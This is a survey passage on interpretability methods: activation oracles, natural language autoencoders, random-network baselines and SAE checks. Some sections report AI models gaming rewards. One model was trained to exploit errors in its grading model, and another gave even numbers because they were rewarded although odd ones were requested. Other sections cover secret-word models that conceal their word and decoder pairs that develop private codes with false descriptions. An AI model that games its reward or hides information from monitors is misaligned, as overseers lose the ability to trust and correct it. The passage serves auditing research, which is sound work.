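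Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond four gates did not clearly reduce it further. The researchers suggest that a network trained on more tasks uses its neurons more efficiently. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid subnetworks in its last few layers alone.

The counts probably overstate how much the explanations disagree. In another XOR network, four of 56 possible formulas matched perfectly. One combines "A or B" with "not both A and B", and another combines "both A and B" with "neither A nor B". These two use the same neurons with the values 0 and 1 reversed, so most people would call them the same explanation. Some of the other differences are real. Two of the four formulas include an extra step in the second hidden layer, and "A or B" can be matched to either of two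 neurons.

These results also do not transfer directly to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs apart from the noise, so an interpretation has few ways to fail. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might disappear in larger models, but think anyone who claims this should show why.

They don't insist that an explanation be unique. If people want only to predict or control a network, several explanations may serve equally well. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Uniqueness matters more for understanding which computation the network performs.

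Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation is enough to find the right one, because an account that uses one more neuron than its rival isn't obviously wrong. They suggest testing each explanation against several criteria and requiring it to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. For example, if two neurons both carry "A or B", a researcher who names only one would have to show that the other makes no difference.

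## Do language models trained to read activations face the same problem?

A decoder that is itself a language model receives another model's activations and a question in plain English, and writes an answer. Researchers don't have to choose a property before training it, as they do with a probe, or an algorithm, as they do with an alignment map. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt named this task LatentQA in 2024, and several groups have since trained more general decoders. These decoders can also give answers that the model under study never worked out. They may recover the input text from the activations and reason from that, or draw on their own knowledge.

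### How an activation oracle works

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a decoder, called an oracle, that starts as a copy of the model being studied (the target). The researcher runs the target on a text and collects its activations at one layer, one vector per token. She then writes the oracle a prompt that gives the layer number, includes one placeholder token for each vector, and asks a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

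After the oracle's second layer, she adds each collected vector v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The formula keeps the direction of v but gives it the same length as h, so vectors from different layers have comparable lengths. The oracle's remaining layers then process the result as usual to generate its answer.

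Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned oracles on about a million examples of three kinds:

- Pan and colleagues' questions about an assistant's instructions. A system prompt might tell the assistant to talk like a pirate, and the oracle has to describe its tone from the activations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a commercial language model wrote both the prompts and the question–answer pairs.
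- Yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, for example about whether a statement is true.
- Context prediction, in which the oracle receives the activations of 1 to 20 tokens and has to write up to 20 tokens that came before or after them.

All the training activations came from the original target model. The researchers usually test an oracle by asking it one direct question and comparing its answer with the known answer. They wrote two phrasings of each question about a hidden secret and used separate prompts to choose the better phrasing.

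### Where the theorem applies

Theorem 1 concerns interventions, so it does not cover an oracle that only reads activations. Such an oracle writes nothing back to the target model, so it cannot set an activation to a value that produces a convenient result.

The data-processing argument applies more directly. If the activations preserve the input, a good enough decoder can answer any question whose answer the input determines. Suppose the target model is given "The Eiffel Tower is in" and a researcher asks the oracle for the country. The oracle could recover the words "Eiffel Tower" and then recall France from its own knowledge, even if the target had not yet retrieved the country. Critics call this recovery of the text "text inversion", and context prediction trains oracles to do something very similar.

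### Answering from the text alone

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether earlier benchmarks could be solved without activations. The benchmarks used questions about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. They trained a decoder on Pan and colleagues' data, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both target and decoder. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model the input text and the question.

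They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from layer 15's activations and gave the reconstruction to the ordinary copy. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| What the answering model received | Currency | Food's country | Athlete's position | Athlete's sport | Product's company | Star's constellation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 79 | 45 | 66 | 84 | 67 | 41 | 64 |
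| Original text | 82 | 58 | 59 | 76 | 67 | 43 | 64 |
| Reconstructed text | 82 | 59 | 58 | 76 | 68 | 42 | 64 |

On average, the activations gave no advantage. With a different model, Ministral-8B, the decoder averaged 61 per cent and the text-only comparison 68 per cent. The decoder did better on the athlete questions with Llama, but this could be because it had learned to answer briefly and an answer counted only if it appeared within 20 tokens.

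These scores show that the benchmark can't be used to tell whether a decoder reconstructs the text or reads the target's conclusions.

Li and colleagues then looked for cases where the target and the decoder had different knowledge. They invented people with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and fine-tuned the target on their biographies. When the attributes fitted the names, the decoder gave the right country 72 per cent of the time. When they shuffled the attributes among the people, its accuracy fell to 3 per cent. The decoder's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so it was apparently guessing from the names. When the attributes were invented too, the decoder scored zero throughout.

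They also did the reverse, training the decoder, but not the target, on invented facts. A faithful decoder should then have been unable to report those facts, but this one averaged 27 per cent across the six attributes. It had averaged 24 per cent in a similar test where the target was trained on the facts too. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these answers were probably lucky guesses. Even so, training the target on the facts made no visible difference to the score.

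### Facts that the prompt does not reveal

Oracle developers use the same idea as a test. They fine-tune a fact into a target model, run the model on a prompt that doesn't mention the fact, and question an oracle trained only on the original model. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word (such as "moon") without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method.

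They also repeated the test with invented people and shuffled attributes, building their own dataset because the original was not public. The target's only input was "My name is" followed by a name. Accuracy averaged about 14 per cent for the three open models, compared with about 5 per cent for untrained copies used as decoders. It was 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5, where the simpler training mixtures did about as well as the full one.

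These scores are low, but they are better evidence than a high score on ordinary new questions. A new question about a currency or a film review still allows both shortcuts, because the text contains the answer or the decoder can supply it from its own weights. In the hidden-fact test, recovering the prompt gives only a name, and the oracle's weights can't contain a fact that the target learned separately. If the oracle beats chance, some of the information must have come through the activations.

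*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes an even tighter comparison. A decoder trained on a base model read the activations of three copies of that model, each fine-tuned with a different secret word. The decoder gave a different answer for each copy, although the prompt was the same. Neither the prompt nor the decoder's own knowledge could produce that difference.

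Another of Karvonen and colleagues' tests with a hidden secret is less strict. The target receives an instruction written in base64, a standard way of encoding text, and follows it without mentioning it. The oracle identified the instruction 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. But because the encoded instruction is in the prompt, an oracle could in principle recover the encoded text and translate it.

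### What a hidden fact leaves open

The oracle may still infer part of its answer instead of reading it from the activations. Suppose the "moon" model is preparing to give hints, so its activations carry "night", "tides" and "orbit". An oracle could work out "moon" from these clues, but its claim that the target model represents the word "moon" at that point would be an inference.

A correct answer also doesn't show that the target model uses the fact in that run. Testing that would take an intervention. The fine-tuned models are artificial too, because, as Karvonen and colleagues note, fine-tuning changes each one in only a few ways, whereas ordinary training changes a model in many. Narrow fine-tuning can also leave traces that are unusually easy to read, so they used secret-word models whose training data was 90 per cent general conversation.

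A wrong answer also doesn't show that the fact is missing from the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can report, and studies concepts that fine-tuned oracles fail to report. The target model's own answers can also depend on how a question is phrased. Karvonen and colleagues' fine-tuned models answered over 80 per cent of open questions about the invented people correctly, but did little better than chance when the same questions were rephrased as yes-or-no questions.

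### The case against current oracles

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the published oracles on safety-related tasks. In one experiment, the target model received either a complete problem, such as one giving a swimming pool's length and width, or one with the dimensions withheld. The researchers found 54 neutral fragments, such as "No, because it's a", that could appear in the model's reasoning in either case. They gave the oracle only the activations from those fragments and asked it about missing information.

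The words were identical but the model's situation differed, so an oracle that read the model's state should often have given different answers. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified what was missing. This is a serious failure if the activations at those few words carry the information. A probe that could distinguish the two situations from those activations would help settle whether they do.

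Another experiment asked the oracle to explain moments when a model abandons a line of reasoning. About 10 per cent of the oracle's explanations were correct and specific, and about 5 per cent remained after the researchers removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. They then changed the earlier reasoning but kept the words at the test point, usually ". Wait", the same. Whenever the oracle correctly changed its explanation, the new explanation repeated a keyword from just before those words.

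Jakkli and colleagues also ran an oracle without activations. They asked it about subjects that Qwen models, which come from China, tend to censor, and it sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it has the same knowledge as the target, and the fine-tuning had apparently weakened its censorship. A researcher who had seen only its answers might have thought it was reading suppressed information from the target's activations.

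Some of their results favour the oracle. When they pushed a model's activations slightly towards a pirate persona, the oracle detected the change while the model's text still looked almost the same. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, concludes that current oracles are disappointing as general safety tools but that their problems look fixable.

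### The developers' reply

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), a reply whose co-authors include Nanda and Karvonen, argues that accuracy makes oracles look worse than they are, because the Qwen oracles often answer "No" to everything. In a task about whether a model was flattering the user, the original oracle had an accuracy of 50 per cent. But its preference for "Yes" over "No" was stronger in a random true case than in a random false one 83 per cent of the time.

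This answers less of the criticism than it may seem to, because Jakkli and colleagues had already used the same ranking measure on their own flattery task and found only 60 per cent. Bauer and colleagues' point about context is more persuasive. When they asked the oracle why a model was about to change its approach, its explanations scored 1.26 out of 5 when it was given the last token's activation and 2.10 when it was given the last 50. The second score was better than the model's own when it was asked with the full text.

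They also changed the training questions. A language model splits a piece of the target's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target's activations on that part. Replacing Pan and colleagues' questions with these raised the average score on a new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where chance is zero. The full set of changes raised it to 0.435.

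Questions of this kind make it harder for an oracle to succeed by repeating nearby words, but they may not rule out a more elaborate shortcut. An oracle that began as a copy of the target model could recover the first part and work out how the target would continue.

Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that their oracle still often invents details. Sampling several answers helps. On the secret-word task, keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed raised accuracy from 46.6 to 94.3 per cent, but only 19.4 per cent of cases met that threshold. Agreement is less reassuring if the oracle has a consistent bias. It seemed to have one when Jakkli and colleagues asked it to predict the results of sums and it kept answering 10 or 12.

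### Decoders with a bottleneck

Some newer designs limit what can pass from the activations to the answer. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compresses the activations into a small number of active concepts, which a decoder uses to predict the text that follows. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) deliberately uses text inversion. One model reconstructs the text from an activation, and another answers questions using only the reconstruction. A reader can then see what the answer is based on, though the reconstruction describes the input more than what the target model does with it.

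Natural language autoencoders use English itself as the bottleneck. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe an activation h in words z, and another, R, to rebuild the activation from the description. Training reduces the average error

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2.$$

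The researchers don't need to know the right description in advance, and no question prompts the decoder towards an answer. The rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the originals.

But a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation without being true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recounts an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), pairs of models trained together on artificial data developed private codes, in which the first model wrote false descriptions that the second relied on to rebuild the activation.

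Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so it probably depended mostly on the descriptions' ordinary meaning. The descriptions still contained many false claims about the input, at a rate that stayed roughly constant during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that further training made descriptions more useful for predicting the target's behaviour but also added unsupported details.

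#### Returning a description to the network

The second model also makes interventions possible, which brings these decoders closer to Theorem 1. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the decoder's description suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the target's activation. When the added difference was large enough, the edit succeeded about half the time, and the new line usually ended in "mouse" or "house".

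The theorem still doesn't apply directly. The description loses information, so the two models do not form an invertible map, and nobody has specified an algorithm whose variables they must match. Unlike DAS, the two models never train on the target's output after an intervention, so they have less opportunity to learn an artificial route to the desired answer, though an edit could still activate one by accident.

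Another edit is more informative because it doesn't mention the expected result. Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and it usually gave an even one. Odd answers were more common after changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description than after a random change to the activation.

#### A decoder that starts with the secret

In their main audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known errors in the model that graded its answers. The Haiku model's training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of those errors. The decoder's descriptions sometimes named the study, even though its training data did not include those documents. Auditing agents that used the decoder could find the root cause of the Haiku model's behaviour without seeing that model's training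 data.

However, the researchers had started the decoder as a copy of the audited model, so it had already learned the contents of the documents. The decoder may therefore have recalled the study without reading it from the activations, which removes one of the main strengths of a hidden-fact test. There is some evidence against pure recall, because decoders trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but did not mention the grading model. This fits earlier evidence about where the audited model represents that idea.

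An auditor may not mind where the answer came from, since either source reveals something the audited model has learned. But the source matters if the claim is that the model was thinking about the study at that moment. Starting the decoder from the original model avoids the problem. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) found that decoders could be reused on lightly fine-tuned models without retraining, and that reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only for the largest of the four models tested.

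### Can a decoder beat the text?

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) return to the text-only comparison with questions that are hard for Qwen3-8B, such as a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language. They gave Qwen either the document or descriptions of its activations at a few random points. Qwen answered more accurately from the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried.

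So the decoder can do more than pass on the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when it read only the documents, so the text contains clues that a capable reader can find. The decoder had also first learned to write descriptions from examples by another Claude model, so it might recover the clues and interpret them better than ordinary Qwen does. Training Qwen to write the same kind of description directly from the text would be a fairer comparison.

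Questions about what a model would have done with a different input are harder to answer from the text. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark to see whether it had caused the error, and tested whether the decoder's descriptions predicted the result. The predictions improved early in the decoder's training, but neither longer training nor a better design improved them further.

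*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar test in which an AI agent predicts how editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The agent sees either the transcript alone or the transcript plus answers from a tool that reads activations, such as an oracle or a natural language autoencoder. Bazzani and Mossing report that several such tools did not improve the agent's predictions. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would do in other circumstances.

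## How can we check that a structure belongs to the network and not to the method?

The simplest check is to apply the same method to a network that shouldn't contain the structure. If a probe or an alignment map finds it there too, finding it in a trained network means little. Conneau and colleagues compared probes on trained and random encoders in 2018, and Sutter and colleagues later did the same with alignment maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test and argues that interpretability needs much more than this test.

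### A dead salmon and a random BERT

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Analysis methods common at the time picked out parts of the salmon's brain whose signal seemed to predict the emotional content. The analysis tested many small volumes of the scan, called voxels, without correcting for the number of tests. If 50,000 voxels contain only noise, and noise passes the threshold once in a thousand tests, about 50 will pass.

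Méloux and colleagues got a similar result from a BERT model with random weights. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens. Several principal components of these averages correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance.

The salmon's brain scan contained only noise, but a randomly initialised BERT carries information about its input, so the probe can learn from the labels how sentences containing "superb" differ from those containing "awful". Correcting for the number of tests would not remove this result, because the probe really can predict sentiment. The mistake would be to credit BERT's training for the probe's success.

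### The test

The researcher first fits her method to the trained network and records a score, such as probe accuracy or IIA. She then draws B networks with the same architecture and random weights, fits the method afresh to each one, and records those scores too. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B + 1},$$

where the numerator counts the random networks that score at least as well as the trained one, plus one.

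For example, suppose a trained network scores higher than all 19 random ones. The p-value is (1 + 0)/(19 + 1) = 1/20, because if training made no difference to the score, each of the 20 networks would be equally likely to score highest. If one random network tied with the trained one, the p-value would be 2/20.

Researchers should report the size of the trained network's lead over the random networks as well as the p-value, which doesn't measure it. Suppose a probe scores 86 per cent on the trained network and averages 80 on the random networks, with a standard deviation of 2, and guessing gives 50. The trained network's score is 36 points above guessing but only 6 points, or three standard deviations, above the random networks' average. The p-value would still be 1/20 if the trained network had beaten the best random network by only a tenth of a point.

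Testing many layers creates the same multiple-comparisons problem as in the salmon study. With 12 independent tests at the 1/20 level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46 per cent. A researcher can avoid this by comparing the network's best score over all 12 layers with each random network's best score over the same layers. Nineteen random networks are still enough for a test at the 1/20 level.

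#### How much of the reported effects remains

Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three probing tasks. For sentiment, they trained linear probes on every layer of BERT and on 20 randomly initialised copies (100 in a later revision). The probes on trained BERT did far better than guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better than the probes on the random copies at any layer. Their lead over the random copies grew in later layers. A probe can get much of its score from the words alone, which leaves training little room to improve that score, so the result doesn't show that BERT lacks a representation of sentiment.

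For parts of speech, only the middle layers remained significant, and the effects were much smaller than when measured against always guessing the most common tag. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Gurnee and Tegmark had presented success at this task as evidence that language models represent space. The random copies of Pythia-160M kept the trained word embeddings, and only the later blocks were random. By the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above these copies. So the test removed some findings and kept others.

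Sutter and colleagues' main result for non-linear alignment maps on indirect object identification would fail this test. If the trained network and 19 random ones all reach an IIA of 100 per cent, every random network ties with the trained one and the p-value is 20/20. On new names, the map failed on the random network, so the trained network would probably pass the test.

The test takes fairly little compute for probes, because researchers don't have to retrain a network and 20 random copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05. It takes more for alignment maps, because a researcher who trains a map on a million interventions has to repeat that training for every random network.

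#### Other comparison networks

Besides networks with random weights, Méloux and colleagues list four other controls: networks with a single block made random, partly trained checkpoints, shuffled labels and random rotations of the activations. Each tests a different claim. For example, a partly trained checkpoint can show whether a score rises when the model learns the task, while a fully random network can only show that training as a whole mattered.

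A rotation is useful when someone claims that individual neurons carry a variable, because it mixes the neurons while keeping all the information. It is useless for an ordinary linear probe. If the probe computes w·h and the rotation Q turns h into Qh, a new probe with weights Qw gives exactly the same answers:

$$(Qw)\cdot(Qh) = w\cdot h.$$

The rotated networks would all tie with the original, whether or not the finding was genuine.

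### Why beating random networks is a low bar

Méloux and colleagues call the removal of such artefacts "a very low bar". A random network preserves much of its input, so comparing against one tests whether a method does better on the trained network than on roughly the raw input. If it does, training has changed something that helps the method. But training might only have made the relevant details easier to read, leaving the probe or the map to do the computation.

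Passing the test also doesn't show which explanation is right. In the experiment with six objects, a RevNet aligned the network almost perfectly with the algorithm the network had been trained to use, and also with a different one. If RevNets reached only 80 per cent alignment with either algorithm on 19 random networks, both algorithms, including the wrong one, would pass with a p-value of 1/20.

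Méloux and colleagues trace this to non-identifiability, meaning the available evidence doesn't determine a unique explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* had already found non-identifiability in tiny networks through exhaustive searches.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trains without labels, so it cannot learn a task from them. Researchers usually judge its dictionary by how well it rebuilds activations and by whether a language model can describe the entries. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested both measures on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

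They trained SAEs on the ordinary models and on three randomised versions: the models at initialisation, trained models with every weight redrawn at random, and trained models with everything except the embeddings redrawn. The redrawn weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As another control, they replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with fresh random noise, so a repeated token got a different vector each time.

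Each SAE was scored on a sample of 100 of its entries. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters described each entry from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other texts were in the right places. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models. Reconstruction measures were also often similar for trained and randomised versions.

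Much of this happens because entries respond to single words. One entry from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to the word "trainers" in its top examples, one of which was about Asics shoes. The language model described the entry as responding to nouns for people who train others, units of measurement and certain abbreviations. An entry like this is easy to score well on, because anyone can spot the word "trainers" in a text.

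Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each entry's activation spreads over different tokens. If p_t is the share that falls on token t, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

An entry that responds only to "small" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different words has 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the randomised ones. Some entries from the trained model had both high entropy and good descriptions, a combination largely missing from the randomised ones. So the SAEs found something different in trained models, but the difference was not visible in the average description score.

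The structure in random models may come from the text. Suppose a word's vector x is a combination of a few features out of many, written x = Dz, where most of the numbers in z are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which is again a combination of the same few features. A random layer can thus pass on structure that it had no part in creating. In toy experiments, random layers with ReLU units also made pure noise look sparser, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

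#### Replies and further baselines

In replies summarised in a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others accepted the results but attributed part of them to the procedure that writes and scores the descriptions. This explanation fits the entropy results, and Heap and colleagues say they aren't claiming that SAEs learn nothing from training. Earlier work had also found clear differences between trained and random networks, in one-layer transformers and in models of chess games.

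In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE. An SAE's encoder decides which entries are active, and its decoder assigns each entry a direction. One of their baselines froze the encoder at random values, another froze the decoder, and a third let each decoder direction move at most about 37 degrees from its random starting point. The table gives their summary comparison for SAEs on real language models.

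| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with individual entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These baselines still learn quite a lot, because researchers train the rest of the SAE as usual. But if a score barely changes when much of the dictionary stays near its random start, that score can't be strong evidence that training found the right dictionary.

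Another check is to train two SAEs on the same data from different random starting points. When EleutherAI did this, only about 53 per cent of the features matched, and many of the unmatched ones were also interpretable. An unmatched feature could still belong to the network, because each SAE may find a different part of a larger set of features. But a researcher who presents one SAE's features as the network's own should explain why a second run produced a different set.

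### Random labels for interventions

Applying the method to a network with random weights tests what training contributed. Keeping the original network but randomising the labels tests how easily the method can produce a comparable result for an arbitrary task. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks use random labels to test probes, and *CausalGym* (2024) adapts them to interventions.

In one of its tasks, a Pythia model should continue a sentence with "he" or "she". A method finds one direction in the activations, and the researchers replace the base input's value along that direction with the source input's. They then measure the change in the log odds of the two words. For the control task, they replace the label "he" with "dog" and "she" with "give" and refit the method. Selectivity is again the real result minus the control result. The table gives averages over all the benchmark's tasks.

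| Pythia model | DAS, effect | DAS, selectivity | Linear probe, effect | Linear probe, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 3.94 | 1.84 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| 410 million | 10.24 | 3.96 | 3.69 | 4.20 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 2.48 | 3.42 | 3.79 |

DAS has by far the largest effect in every model, but subtracting the control removes most of it, and the probe is more selective than DAS in the larger models. The probe's selectivity can exceed its effect because its direction sometimes makes the arbitrary word less likely. DAS uses the network's output during training, so it can be trained to find a direction that leads to "dog" as readily as one that leads to "he". It also found some effect in a newly initialised model. These results all come from interventions on a single linear direction, the most restricted kind of map.

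The control rules out the explanation that DAS can connect a difference in the input to whatever output the researcher wants. It provides less evidence about whether the network itself represents the distinction, because "dog" and "give" divide the sentences in the same way as "he" and "she". A network with a variable for gender might therefore still get a high control score. Dividing the sentences at random would also test whether DAS can produce a distinction that the network doesn't represent.

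### Rival algorithms

Méloux and colleagues note that IIA evaluates only one hypothesis at a time. A researcher who reports a high IIA for one algorithm should therefore also fit plausible rival algorithms with the same kind of map, the same amount of data and the same search.

The comparison should concentrate on interventions for which the algorithms predict different outputs. Suppose two algorithms agree on 90 per cent of the test interventions, and the network's outputs match the first algorithm's predictions on all of them. With a single fixed map, the second algorithm would still score 90 per cent overall, but on the interventions where the two disagree, the first would score 100 per cent and the second zero. But if we use a separate flexible map for each algorithm, both can score 100 per cent even on those interventions, as in the XOR example.

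A lower score for the rival can also mislead, because some algorithms are harder to fit than others. The RevNet failed on the algorithm that copies x₁ even though a suitable map exists. A researcher can check for this by fitting both algorithms to random networks as well. The scores in the table are invented.

| Network | Algorithm A | Algorithm B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
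| Random, average | 85% | 70% | 15 points |

Algorithm A leads by 15 points on the trained network, but it has the same lead on random networks, which use neither algorithm. So the lead is no evidence that the trained network uses A. If the lead on random networks averaged zero and varied little, a 15-point lead on the trained network would be far more convincing.

Comparing rival algorithms can rule out only the ones somebody thought of. A researcher can list every possible algorithm for a tiny network, but a list for a language model may leave out the right one.

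### Networks with a known algorithm

Researchers can test a method on networks whose structure they already know. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, turns a human-written program into transformer weights. These weights look rather different from those that gradient descent usually produces, so a method that works on them may not work on trained networks.

*InterpBench* (2024) makes more realistic test cases by training 86 transformers, each to have a chosen mechanism. Its training method extends the one Sutter and colleagues used for their six-object networks by also training the parts outside the chosen mechanism to have no effect on the output.

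Its main experiment compares methods that search for a circuit, the parts of a network responsible for a task. ACDC was substantially better at finding the true circuits than Subnetwork Probing, and about as good as a version of Edge Attribution Patching. Without known circuits, the researchers could have compared only how well each circuit reproduced the network's output, which a wrong circuit can also do.

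The known mechanisms in *InterpBench* consist of whole components, such as attention heads, so the benchmark provides little evidence yet about methods like DAS or SAEs, which look for directions within an activation. *InterpBench* suggests training models with known subspaces as a next step.

To test SAEs, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, three of four SAE designs captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, so reconstruction alone was a poor measure of feature recovery. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while another design recovered 3 of the 3,200.

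Failure on a known case is good evidence against a method, at least for structures of that kind. *InterpBench* goes further and says a method that fails such a test won't give faithful results in leading language models. That's plausible, but the artificial networks could be difficult in ways that natural ones are not. A pass is harder to interpret, because large models may contain redundant or mixed mechanisms that the test's designers never built in.

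### Predictions fixed before the test

Psychologists responded to their replication crisis partly by registering hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Méloux and colleagues mention this as an option for interpretability. A researcher would write down the algorithm, layer, type of map, number of random networks and main score, then run the test once on fresh inputs.

A researcher who can choose from 12 layers, five map sizes and three ways of pairing sentences has 180 possible analyses. If she fixes one in advance, she can't pick the best of the 180 and report it as the only one she tried. The map she fixed could still learn the task itself, so she still needs the random networks and the rivals.

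The prediction is most useful if it would be unlikely without the proposed algorithm. Suppose the algorithm implies that an intervention will make a model answer 47 to an addition problem whose correct answer is 57. If there were 100 equally likely answers, a guess would be right one time in 100, compared with one time in two for a yes-or-no question. Three such guesses on independent problems would all be right one time in a million. If the researcher had trained the map to produce these answers on similar problems, a success would show only that the training had generalised.

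### Two aims and what each requires

Why these controls matter depends on what someone wants from an explanation. Many mechanistic interpretability researchers want to find the algorithm that the network actually runs, an aim philosophers would call realist. Méloux and colleagues prefer a pragmatic aim. They treat an explanation as a simplified model of the network, judge it by how well it answers a chosen range of questions, and want its uncertainty stated.

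They write the error of an explanation e as

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(N),\, S_e(q))\big].$$

Here q is a question about the network N, such as what it would output after a certain intervention, and μ weights each question by how often it comes up. The network's actual answer is q(N), the explanation's answer is S_e(q), and D measures the difference between them. IIA is one minus this error when the questions are interchange interventions and each wrong output counts as an error of 1. An explanation is therefore good or bad only relative to a choice of questions.

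Suppose units A and B each copy an input x, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. One explanation is that only A carries the signal, and another is that only B does. If a researcher tests each explanation by switching off the unit it leaves out, both pass, because either unit alone produces the correct output.

She then sets x to 1 and switches off only A. The first explanation predicts an output of 0, but the output stays at 1 because of B. Switching off only B refutes the second explanation in the same way. The remaining explanation is that either unit alone is sufficient.

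Before these extra interventions, someone with the realist aim had two incompatible explanations and no good reason to prefer either. Someone with the pragmatic aim could have used either to predict the network's ordinary outputs, but she could not have relied on the first if she wanted to stop the behaviour by switching off A. She should have reported that both explanations fit the evidence but predicted different effects of switching off A.

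| Situation | Aim: find the network's own algorithm | Aim: predict and control the network |
|---|---|---|
| Two explanations fit equally well | The question is still open | Either will do if they agree on the intended uses; otherwise report both |
| An intervention works through a normally dormant pathway | The finding is wrong | The intervention is usable if it works reliably |
| The explanation fails on new inputs | The network may use another algorithm there | The failure matters if people will rely on it there |
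| Evidence needed | Interventions that eliminate the rivals | Measured error on the intended uses, with its uncertainty |

Researchers who pursue the pragmatic aim still need controls. Méloux and colleagues point out that a test of usefulness can still produce spurious findings, or "dead salmons", if it has no comparison network and no estimate of uncertainty. For instance, a tool might appear to help people predict a model's mistakes when the input text alone would have helped them just as much.

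A researcher can't get a unique explanation by asking fewer questions either. An explanation that answers a set of questions perfectly also answers every subset perfectly, so removing questions can't rule out any perfect explanations and may add more. She can get a unique explanation by considering fewer candidates, but then its uniqueness partly reflects her choice of candidates.

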